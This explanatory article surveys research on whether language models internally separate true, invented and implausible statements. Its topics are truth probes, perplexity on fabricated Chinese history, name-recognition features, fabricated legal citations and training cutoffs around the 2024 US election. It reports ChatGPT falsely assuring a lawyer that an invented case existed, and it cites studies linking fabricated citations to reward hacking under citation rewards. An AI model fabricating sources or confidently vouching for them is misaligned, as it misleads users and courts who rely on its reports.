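A model with training data into 2025 has processed many reports that Trump won the 2024 election, so it may well process a sentence saying that Trump won differently from one saying that Harris won. Researchers have looked for such differences in a model's activations, in the probability it assigns to the text, and in features that respond to names. They tested cities, medicines, household events, Chinese history and athletes, not the election. Their methods separated real things from invented ones, but a method can do that by detecting plausibility or familiarity instead of truth.

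### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers start with labelled statements, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France" (true) and "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" (false). They run each statement through the model and save the activations from one layer, which is one stage in the model's series of arithmetic steps. Usually they take the activations at the last token. This gives a list of numbers for each statement, often thousands of them, written h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results and adds a constant:

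score(h) = w · h + b

The simplest choice for w is the average h of the true statements minus the average h of the false ones. The constant b then puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. The other common choice is logistic regression, which converts the score to a number between 0 and 1,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

and adjusts w and b until p is as close as possible to 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones.

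Suppose a model computed only two numbers for each statement, with these made-up values:

| Statement about 2024 | Label | h |
|---|---|---|
| Harris won California | true | (4, 3) |
| Trump won Texas | true | (0, 3) |
| Harris won Texas | false | (4, 1) |
| Trump won California | false | (0, 1) |

The true statements have average activations of (2, 3) and the false ones (2, 1), so w = (0, 2) and b = −4. If "Trump won Ohio" has activations (0.5, 2.8), its score is 2 × 2.8 − 4 = 1.6, which is above zero, so the probe correctly labels the statement true. The logistic formula converts this score to 0.83.

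The first number depends on the candidate's name, and it cancels out because each candidate appears in one true statement and one false one. Fitting the probe on only the two California statements would give w = (4, 2) and b = −12. That probe would be right about California but wrong about Ohio, where "Trump won" would score −4.4, because it would detect Harris's name instead of truth. High accuracy on statements like those used for fitting is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth, so researchers also test probes on new topics.

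Azaria and Mitchell established the approach in 2023, using a neural network instead of the linear formula. In the same year, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that uses pairs of contrasting statements and needs less labelling. Marks and Tegmark used the difference of averages in 2024. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) review this work and object to three assumptions that most of the older probes make: that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one line, that the last token carries the signal, and that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned. The last assumption would fail badly on the election if someone labelled "Harris won" false and fitted a probe to a model whose data stopped at the end of 2023, because that model could not have learned the result.

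### New topics and made-up places

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They assembled three sets of about 7,000 to 8,500 statements, on where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. They fitted each probe to one set and scored it on the others. The older probes did moderately well on their own topic but poorly on the others. Orgad and colleagues also found probes that fail to generalise across datasets, according to *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026).

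Each of the three sets also has statements about things that exist neither in the world nor in fiction, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The researchers class these as neither true nor false for the model, since its weights support neither the claim nor its denial. To let the older probes also answer "neither", they added conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If it returned both labels or none, they counted the statement as "neither". The probes still often labelled statements about made-up places true or false with confidence. By the same definition, both election sentences are "neither" for the 2023 model, and an older probe could well have given one of them a high score.

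Their own probe has three classifiers, for true, false and neither, and combines the three scores into probabilities. It uses every token, because the truth of "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be determined until the word "Latvia". It transferred to new topics better than any other probe they tried. The directions for "true" and "false" were nearly independent rather than opposite. Their effective rank, which is 1 when two directions lie on a single line and 2 when they are fully independent, averaged 1.93.

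They also tested whether these directions affect what a model writes. Just before a statement's last words, they shifted the activations forwards and backwards along the "true" direction and measured how the probability of the correct ending changed compared with a random ending of the same length. The standardised effect was 0.439 for their probe and 0.155 for the difference of averages, so the direction has some influence on the output.

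It is harder to say that the direction represents truth. "Mâcon" and "France" presumably occur together in training text far more often than "Dharān" and "Ecuador", so a probe could separate the two statements by familiarity. The negated statements in the sets are a partial control. "The city of Riga is not located in Estonia" is true, but a probe that only detected matching names would label it false, and would label the same sentence with "Latvia" true. A stronger control would use false claims that many people repeat, such as Trump's supposed victory in 2020, but the researchers deliberately kept to simple relations with an undisputed answer. Familiarity is a bigger problem for the "neither" class, because every example contains an unfamiliar name and the probe may have learned to detect invented words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing it on statements from after a model's training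 data ends, which would be unsupported without containing strange names.

Fiction is a useful intermediate case because a model may have read a lot about a place that doesn't exist. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", with statements full of invented words. The researchers asked 21 models whether true statements were true, false or neither, once with no introduction and once after 100 statements of one of these types. After 100 statements about cities with invented names, the median model stopped accepting 51 or 53 percent of the true city statements it had accepted before, depending on how the researchers had built the names. The figure was 27 percent after 100 fictional statements, and 17 percent when those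 statements were true within their stories.

These percentages measure how a prompt changes answers, and the same comparison with probes gave much smaller ones. Dies and colleagues refitted probes with the fictional or made-up statements relabelled as true, then counted how many true statements the new probes rejected. The rate stayed below 2 percent for cities, 4 percent for medicines and 8 percent for words. Because the count covers only true statements, a low rate doesn't show that a probe can separate fiction from fact. Testing that would require scoring new fictional statements with an unaltered probe.

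Dies and colleagues also ranked the types of statement by the probability that the models gave to the object, such as the country in a statement about a city. True statements ranked highest, followed by false statements, fiction, and made-up names. Truth and familiarity were therefore correlated even in carefully built data, and a probe that tracked only this probability would have looked like a truth probe. Recency in training may be another confound. A later section covers it, along with what probes do when researchers implant false facts.

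### Events that could not happen

Harris did not win, but her victory was quite possible, and some forecasts gave it even odds. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether models represent how possible an event is, using four categories: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). The last is inconceivable because the sentence makes no sense in any possible world.

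Their material consisted of sentences that differ in one element, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" (inconceivable). By an estimate they cite, sentences of all four categories are about equally frequent in ordinary text, which makes familiarity a less likely explanation for any difference. For each pair they took the activations at the final full stop and subtracted one from the other. The average of these differences is a direction:

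v = average of [h(probable sentence) − h(impossible sentence)]

To classify a new pair, they computed v · h for each sentence and labeled the one with the larger result probable. They did the same for every pairing of the four categories. They tested eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

The directions came from one dataset and were tested on three others with different kinds of oddity, such as biological impossibilities. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated every pair of categories in those datasets at least as well as the probability of the whole sentence did. Results for the smaller models were mixed. Some test sentences could mislead a method based on probability. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense, but "microscope" fits the topic. Replacing it with "traveler"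 gives a sentence that makes sense but is less expected. Sentence probability systematically picked the wrong sentence in such pairs, but the directions mostly did not.

Adding the directions to the activations also changed what the models wrote. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" as "spoon". Its completions included "snake" and "video game" when it was pushed towards the impossible, and "smile" when it was pushed towards the inconceivable.

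Lepori and colleagues then used three of the directions to predict what share of people would place a sentence in each category. These predictions matched people's answers more closely than predictions based on sentence probability. The table gives examples for the larger Gemma-2-9B, with the estimated or actual share of people who call each event possible.

| "Someone is about to ..." | People | From the directions | From sentence probability |
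|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

This is good evidence that models represent plausibility separately from the probability of the words, but not that they represent whether an event happened. The direction between probable and improbable also correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely an event is, as a measure of plausibility should. Someone could test this on the election by comparing an unusual event that happened with an ordinary one that didn't. Biden's withdrawal less than four months before the vote was unusual, while a Harris win in Pennsylvania would not have been surprising. If the direction ranks the Pennsylvania sentence as more probable, it tracks plausibility, and a different direction would have to mark Biden's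 withdrawal as real.

### Surprise at invented history

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model, with 318 million parameters, from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. Because they had collected the whole corpus themselves, they could count how often any phrase occurred in it. They then wrote 92 prompts about real past events, 92 about fabricated ones and 92 that were half true, and computed the model's perplexity on each, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

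| Type of prompt | Example | Mean perplexity | Compared with real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | The general Huo Qubing marches from Longxi | 31.3 | 1 |
| Fabricated | Emperor Taizong sends Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 | 2.39 |
| Semi-fabricated | Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 | 4.24 |

All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values below one in a million. But the scores vary widely within each group, with standard deviations of 26.3, 52.5 and 94.4. If the scores followed bell curves, which is only a rough approximation, a random fabricated prompt would have a higher perplexity than a random real one about 77 percent of the time. So invented events are typically less predictable to the model than real ones, but a single score is not a reliable way to tell them apart.

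The same order appeared in English when the four GPT-2 models, which OpenAI released in 2019, were tested on 30 prompts of each type. The largest had a mean perplexity of 10.2 for real events, 25.7 for fabricated ones and 39.5 for semi-fabricated ones. Its perplexity for fabricated events was 2.51 times that for real ones, compared with 1.70 times for the smallest model. But the false sentence "Napoleon Bonaparte was the first person to send an email" had a perplexity of 7.9, lower than the 9.3 for a true one about the American colonies declaring independence in 1776. Two small Japanese models showed no significant difference between real and invented history, while a larger one did.

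The half-true prompts scored worst, even though they contain more truth than the fabricated ones. Chen and colleagues explain this by what the true opening leads the model to predict. Su Shi did pass the examination that year, so the model predicts the sort of thing that histories say about him, and the art of flying fits badly. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, but a few very improbable ones can outweigh many ordinary ones. A ten-token sentence with eight tokens at a probability of 0.2 and two at 0.001 has a perplexity of about 14, compared with 5 if all ten were at 0.2.

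This probably explains part of the result, but the two groups of prompts are less different than their names suggest, because many fabricated prompts also name real people. Li Jing was a real general, and another fabricated prompt has the real traveller Zhang Qian returning from India. A semi-fabricated prompt adds something invented to an event that took place, whereas the central event of a fabricated prompt never happened. The content of the invention also seems to matter. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, a prompt about a real voyage by the admiral Zheng He had a perplexity of 133.7 when he brought back the art of flight and 41.8 when he brought back a "thousand-mile mirror", a telescope. Both gifts are made up, but the art of flight is far less plausible. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could attach the same invention to a real event and to an imaginary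 one, and then vary the invention while keeping the event fixed.

Genre also affects perplexity. An example in which a phoenix lands on the altar while the emperor sacrifices at Mount Tai had a perplexity of 19.9, lower than the 27.1 for Li Jing's real campaign against the Turks. Old Chinese histories often report omens, which probably made the phoenix easy to predict.

The phrase counts are evidence that familiarity separates real events from invented ones. Chen and colleagues found that their complete prompts about real events appeared at most once in the training text, and they conclude that the model was not just recalling sentences. But the phrase for Huo Qubing's march from Longxi appeared 40 times, while the phrases for two invented events, a campaign against the Arab Empire and Zhang Qian's return from India, never appeared. The model could therefore have learned which names and actions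 occur together without having anything like a record of what happened, though in a sense that is what learning history from text involves. A good control would match real and invented events for how often their parts occur together. For the election, that means comparing "Trump won Wisconsin" with a false claim that people discussed just as much, but most invented events were never discussed that much.

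The model's answers did not reflect these differences. When Chen and colleagues asked it questions, phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in 8.3 percent of its replies on familiar topics and only 3.5 percent on unfamiliar ones. They suggest that the model was copying old texts in which officials politely say they do not know before giving a full answer. The model had not been trained on human ratings, which is how chatbots usually learn to say that they don't know something.

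### Known and unknown names

Some invented events involve people, places or lawsuits that no training text mentions, so a model needs only to detect that the name is new. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in the activations that do roughly this. They worked mainly with two sizes of Gemma 2 and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models to complete facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as the sum of a few directions from a very large set:

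h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + constant

Most of the a values are zero for any given text. For every direction d, the researchers compared how often it was active, meaning its a value was above zero, on known and unknown names. Across all four types, one direction was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another almost only on unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

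These features affect the model's answers. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma refuse to answer almost every question, even one about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature could lead it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Part of the mechanism is in the model's attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Some heads normally fetch facts about a name, and the unknown-name feature reduced how much they drew from the name. The effects on refusal were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

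Ferrando and colleagues considered whether the features only measured surprise, since famous names are easier to predict. They compared feature activity with the probability of each token in a large sample of web text and found almost no correlation (0.067 at most). The features therefore differ from perplexity, but they still don't show whether someone is real. Leo Barnhorst, a real basketball player, counted as unknown because the smaller Gemma couldn't recall facts about him.

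Recent songs are a clearer example. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 real songs released after the models' cutoffs. The unknown-name feature was active on 53 percent of the titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55 percent in the larger one and 76 percent in Llama. The known-name feature was active on 6, 22 and 13.4 percent, respectively. A feature that marked real things as real would have to respond to these titles as it does to those of old songs, and no feature could do that for a title missing from the training data.

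To test whether models respond to familiarity or to reality, Brzezinka compared famous, obscure and invented names in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For athletes, cities, writers and musicians, he used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that sound Polish. He measured how strongly a model's activity is concentrated in a few of its numbers, just after the question and before any answer. He reports AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The measure separated famous names from invented ones at 0.95 to 1.00, and from obscure real ones at 0.96 to 1.00. A measure of reality would have grouped the obscure villages with Warsaw. The relevant test for detecting inventions compares obscure real names with invented ones of similar length and spelling,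 because fame can't help there.

A model can also recognize a name and still state false things about it. The smallest Polish model separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but under a strict standard it gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes. The largest gave fully correct answers about 19. Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. Telling right answers from wrong ones about famous athletes was also much harder than telling famous names from invented ones. On a similar task, Ferrando and colleagues had some success separating another Gemma chat model's right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.73), using a feature in the model that is active on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation".

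Features that recognise names can do very little to separate the real result of the 2024 election from an invented one. Both candidates were among the most written-about people in the world, so these features should respond to "Trump" and "Harris" alike, whichever of them the sentence calls the winner.

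## Can a model tell a real court case from an invented one?

Features that recognise names are more useful for lawsuits than for the election, because most lawsuits involve people a model has never read about. Lawsuits also make a clean test, because anyone can put invented names and numbers into the standard form of a citation. Lawyers cite a decision by the parties' names, the volume and page where it was printed, the court and the year. For example, "*Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984)" refers to a 1984 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, that starts on page 1153 of volume 738 of the Federal Reporter's second series.

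Checking a citation's format therefore doesn't show whether the case is real. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that produced about ten times as many citations per answer after training with a reward for citing. An automatic format check passed all 12 case names in one set of the trained model's answers, but only a database lookup could show which were real.

Public records usually show whether a court case is real. Anyone can look up the volume and page in a library, in Westlaw (a paid legal database) or in CourtListener (a free one), or ask the court's clerk. Showing that a case does not exist takes more work. For a set of questions with no correct citation, Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared each candidate with titles in four databases, allowing for small spelling differences, then used a program to reject any that were too close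 in meaning to a real work.

### Asking a model whether a case exists

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, gave four models from 2023 the names, citations and years of real cases and asked whether each case was real, yes or no. They drew the cases at random, 5,000 each from the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district courts, where trials take place. A model that always answered "yes" would have had a perfect score, so they repeated the test with invented cases, such as "*SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262". The table shows how often each model answered "yes".

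| Model | Real Supreme Court cases | Invented Supreme Court cases | Real district court cases | Invented district court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 0% | 83% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 66% | 100% | 97% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 95% | 17% | 98% | 71% |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 70% | 0% | 76% | 0% |

If half the district court cases on a list were real and half were invented, only 51 percent of the cases GPT-3.5 classified as real would be real, barely more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. For GPT-4 the figure would be 93 percent, and 16 percent of the cases it classified as invented would be real.

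GPT-4 accepted about four in five real cases and almost no invented ones, which doesn't fit Dahl and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tend to deny that a case exists whether or not it is real. The conclusion fits Llama 2 better. When the prompt began with three worked examples, two real cases and an invented one, Llama 2 denied the existence of every real case at all three levels.

GPT-4's success may still have had little to do with remembering the cases. It accepted 83 percent of the real district court cases as real, but when asked which court had decided them, it was wrong 83 percent of the time. It also named the wrong author for 80 percent of the Supreme Court's majority opinions. A model might recognise a case without recalling details, but it might also reject invented cases because their names sound invented. The name "SolarFlare Technologies" would look odd in a sample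 of real cases that goes back to the eighteenth century. A fairer test would build the invented cases by recombining the parties of real ones from the same court and period.

On questions about case details with checkable answers, the models' overall error rates ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. Errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for district courts. Dahl and colleagues also scored each Supreme Court case with PageRank, which gives a case a high score when other high-scoring cases cite it. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply for cases above the 90th percentile. Errors were least common for decisions from 1953 to 1969 and most common for the oldest and newest decisions. The models made almost no errors when asked which court had decided a Supreme Court case. The citation reveals the answer, because only Supreme Court decisions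 appear in the series abbreviated "U.S.", so a model could answer correctly even for a case that never existed.

Two other tests used real cases but invented something about them. In the first, models had to say what a judge had argued in a dissent, though that judge had not dissented. In the second, they had to give the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it has never overruled. For Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 accepted the false dissent 69 percent of the time and the false overruling 53 percent of the time. PaLM 2 accepted them almost every time. Llama 2 hardly ever did, but often because it denied that the case or the justice existed. A model that recognises *Brown v. Board of Education* therefore needs separate knowledge to reject an invented dissent in it.

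### A famous case, an obscure one and an invented one

A New York lawyer learned in 2023 how little a model's assurance can be worth. In a passenger's suit against the airline Avianca, he filed several precedents that ChatGPT had made up. As Judge Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that Westlaw had it. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that the court had never issued the decision. (If ChatGPT's earlier answers were still in the chat, they were part of its context and would have made a "yes" more probable.)

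The text that ChatGPT produced for *Varghese* cited another invented case, *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp.* Castel found that a real decision appears on the page cited for *Holliday*, so the real and invented cases form a matched pair. The table also includes a famous case for comparison.

| Case | Citation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Brown v. Board of Education* | 347 U.S. 483 (1954) | real, famous |
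| *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* | 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | real, obscure |
| *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp.* | 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | invented |

A model trained on ordinary English text will have processed *Brown* many times, along with facts that fit it, such as school segregation and Chief Justice Earl Warren. *Gibbs* and *Holliday* differ only in their names. They have the same volume, page, court and year, so any test of whether the citation looks right must give the same result for both.

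If a model's training data mentioned neither lawsuit, nothing in its weights would connect either pair of parties to a court. Its activations for the two citations would still differ, but only because of what it had learned about the names from other texts. Maxwell House is a well-known coffee brand, so a feature that detects familiar names might respond more strongly to *Gibbs*, and it would respond more strongly to an invented *Holliday v. Maxwell House* for the same reason.

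How strongly a failure to recognise a case counts against it depends on how famous the case would be if it were real. Suppose half the cases on a list are real, and a model recognises a share r of the real ones and none of the invented ones. Then

P(real | not recognised) = (1 − r) / (2 − r)

For supposed landmark decisions, r might be 0.95, and a case the model doesn't recognise would have only a 5 percent chance of being real. For obscure appeals court decisions r might be 0.1, and the chance would be 47 percent, almost what it was before anyone asked the model. (Both values of r are made up.)

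This example will not work on every model, because Castel states in his published opinion that *Holliday* does not exist, and the press covered the fake precedents widely. A model with training data from after June 2023 may have read more about *Varghese* than about *Gibbs*, and could reject *Varghese* just because people had written that it was invented. An experimenter would need newly invented cases that nobody has publicly identified as fake.

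A complete invented opinion is easier to catch than an invented one-line citation, which seldom contains enough to contradict itself. The *Varghese* text starts with a claim over the death of George Varghese and then describes a passenger called Anish Varghese who could not board an overbooked flight. A model could detect that conflict without having read anything about the lawsuit.

### Signs of fabrication inside the model

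If a model's activations differ when it makes up a citation, a probe might help flag the citation for the reader. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes linear probes for academic references, each covering one field, such as the authors, title or year. The probes are fitted on equal numbers of real and fabricated examples, so a probe can't score well by always giving the same answer. The next step is to apply a probe fitted on one field to the others. If a probe for invented authors also detects invented titles, the fields share a signal of fabrication, but if it does no better than chance, each field has its own.

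*Holliday* would be a hard case for this approach. The volume, page, court and year all belong to a real decision, and the name would be unremarkable in another citation. The error is in the combination, so a probe would have to detect that the model's page number does not match the name before it.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) covers more kinds of invented items, including people, organisations, places, dates and citations. It tests linear probes and small neural networks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and compares them with measures of the model's uncertainty. A second language model with web search labels each item by checking whether it exists. These labels could train the probe to confuse obscure cases with invented ones, because a real case that the search misses will be labelled "invented".

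Naboulsi's question set is better suited to separating the two. It covers US case law, science and medicine. In each subject, a third of the questions concern well-known works, a third concern real works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third have no correct answer. He limited the real works to those published before 2023, and replaced 45 legal opinions that were too recent for the models to have learned about. In one experiment, he tests whether a linear probe can detect fabrication in the activations. He committed in advance to interpreting a near-chance result as the probe failing to transfer between tasks, because a weak probe doesn't prove that the activations lack the information. As in Brzezinka's tests on names, the informative comparison is between the questions about obscure works and those with no correct answer.

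Researchers without access to a model's activations can estimate its confidence from its answers. Dahl and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the model's most probable answer as its confidence. The models were overconfident, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors of the four models, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than PaLM 2's or GPT-3.5's did.

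### Newer models and legal search

Courts are still finding invented cases in legal filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had an estimated 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the vendor blog Vaquill. The real number of filings must be higher, since the database includes only those that led to a court decision. The growth may come from more people using models and judges checking more often, so it doesn't show that models have become worse.

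In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as fabricated if it matched no real case or if its name belonged to a different one, as with *Holliday*. The rate was about 25 percent for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. GPT-4o fabricated fewer cases than GPT-3.5 even though it cited less prominent ones. Other courts had cited the median case from one GPT-4o release 105 times, compared with more than 500 times for the median case from GPT-3.5.

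Fabrication also depends on what the user asks for. In the Avianca case, the lawyer had typed "show me more cases". Naboulsi tested open models before and after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fabrication rose from 4.8 percent to 56.7 percent. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the assistants but not in the three untuned models, and the difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi suggests that training may have rewarded answers that looked well sourced, but he considers this unproven because the models may simply have been following instructions.

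Liu and colleagues also tested whether models can spot bad citations. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeals briefs, ranging from citations that don't exist to slightly altered quotations. Without search tools, GPT-5 found 58 percent of the errors, and 37 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong. With legal and web search, it found 84 percent, and 41 percent of its flags were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the 2026 model Opus 4.8 with search, found fewer errors than GPT-5 with search (63 percent), but 76 percent of its flags were correct.

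With search, every model in the researchers' own system except the small Qwen3-8B found more than 80 percent of the nonexistent citations and of the mismatched names. The nonexistent citations were easier to spot than most inventions in real filings, because the researchers gave them implausible numbers, such as volume 446 of a California series in its fourth edition. The mismatched names are closer to *Holliday*, since every part of the citation comes from some real case.

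Commercial legal research tools also search a case database before they answer, but a search can return the wrong case or miss the right one. A preregistered evaluation cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that such tools still produced false or unsupported material for 17 to 33 percent of queries.

A model with search can also mistake an obscure real case for an invented one. In the test by Liu and colleagues, looking up 132 correct citations in CourtListener, whose coverage is incomplete, returned nothing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of them as fabricated. GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and confirmed 40 of the others by searching more widely.

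## How does the training cutoff shape what models say about the 2024 election?

Most of the court cases in these tests were old enough for a model to have read about them. The 2024 election is more recent, and several well-known models, including some released in 2025, have training data that ends before it. The single date a developer gives as a model's training cutoff can be months or years away from the point at which the model's answers get worse.

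Developers state a training cutoff to tell users when answers may become unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model may still have learned about later events. Some developers' cutoffs cover only the main stage of training, and people who rate the model's answers afterwards can pass on newer facts. The release date is a safer limit, because most developers don't change a model's weights after release. A model released before 5 November 2024 and not changed since can't have learned the result in training.

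Cheng and colleagues, in *Dated Data* (2024), introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model knows a particular source. They measured a model's perplexity on versions of the source from different dates and took the date of the version with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff. This date was often far from the model's stated cutoff, particularly for newer models. One reason is that large collections of web pages contain many pages older than the collection's date. Another is that developers fail to remove every near-duplicate, so old versions of a document remain alongside the new one. A user who asks for tax advice may therefore get the rules of 2022 from a model with a stated cutoff in 2023.

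Even if every document were correctly dated, the training data would probably contain relatively little text about the last months before a cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years. A model with data to December 2024 was trained on only a few weeks of text about anything that happened in November, which is very little for most news. The election result was so widely reported that a few weeks may be enough for a model to name the winner, even if it can answer almost no other questions about that month.

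### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used dated news questions to find the date after which models' answers get worse. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model turn them into some 8,400 questions, and picked out 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the news came out, such as who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Each model had to give a short answer or write "I don't know". A second language model then scored how well the answer matched the correct one, from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters.

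The researchers put the scores in date order and ran a changepoint algorithm, which looks for dates that divide a series into stretches with different averages. In a common version of the method, the algorithm chooses the dates that minimise

Σ (score − average score of its stretch)² + β × (number of dates)

Every extra date makes the first term smaller, so the penalty β keeps the algorithm from adding a date for each small dip. The algorithm can find more than one drop, which is useful if a developer trained a model in several stages.

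The table gives their results for ten models, ordered by the cutoffs they collected from developers' documents. The last column gives the cutoff each model stated when they asked it.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured drops | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sept 2021 | Sept 2021, Apr 2022 | Sept 2021 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Aug 2023 | Apr 2023, Aug 2023 | 2021 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
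| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | Sept 2023, Mar 2024 | Sept 2022 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | Sept 2023 | Sept 2021 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | Nov 2023 |
| *Election, 5 November 2024* | | | |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | Apr 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Mar 2024, June 2024 | July 2024 |

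GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, also belongs above the election row. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its stated cutoff as September 2024, and the paper's test on economic data and share prices put the end of its knowledge in the third quarter of that year.

Of the three models below the election row, Grok 4 has a stated cutoff of November 2024, so its data may or may not include the result. Its average score stayed at 1.67 out of 2 until a drop on 18 November, nearly two weeks after the vote. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.93 between its two drops, a period that includes the election, and declined 47 percent of the questions from that period. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 percent of questions about events after June 2024, although its stated cutoff is seven months later. Its developer may have trained it to decline questions about recent events, or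 it may have had very little data on them, and the scores would be the same in either case.

A model's measured cutoff also depends on the questions used to test it. For Llama 3.3 70B, Meta states a cutoff of December 2023, while Pęzik and colleagues placed the last drop in its performance at September 2023. Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on financial figures fell to chance after mid-2021. Few facts get as much coverage as the winner of a US presidential election, so tests that use share prices or minor news are likely to set the cutoff too early for questions about who won.

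### What chatbots answered

Few published records exist of models' answers to the exact question "Who won the 2024 election?", so the closest evidence comes from questions about the campaign, earlier elections and other news. A response may be correct, outdated, confidently wrong, or a refusal.

A model can answer correctly from its weights, from a search or by luck. According to the NZ Herald, Microsoft's Copilot, which searches the web, was right about Biden's withdrawal on 21 July 2024 almost immediately when reporters asked directly. Luck matters more for the election than for most news, because there were only two likely winners. Pęzik and colleagues note the same problem with a question about a tennis semi-final, which a model with no information would get right half the time.

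Models often decline to answer election questions for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Before the 2024 vote, neither Copilot nor Google's Gemini would say who had won the 2020 election, according to The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft rightly lack confidence in their AI chatbots*. Google said that Gemini avoided all election results worldwide. On the day Biden withdrew, Copilot would not say who was running for president, although it could say that he had dropped out. On election day, ChatGPT referred users to news sites such as the Associated Press, according to *AI Searches on the 2024 Presidential Election Have Mixed Results*, a reposted Business Insider article.

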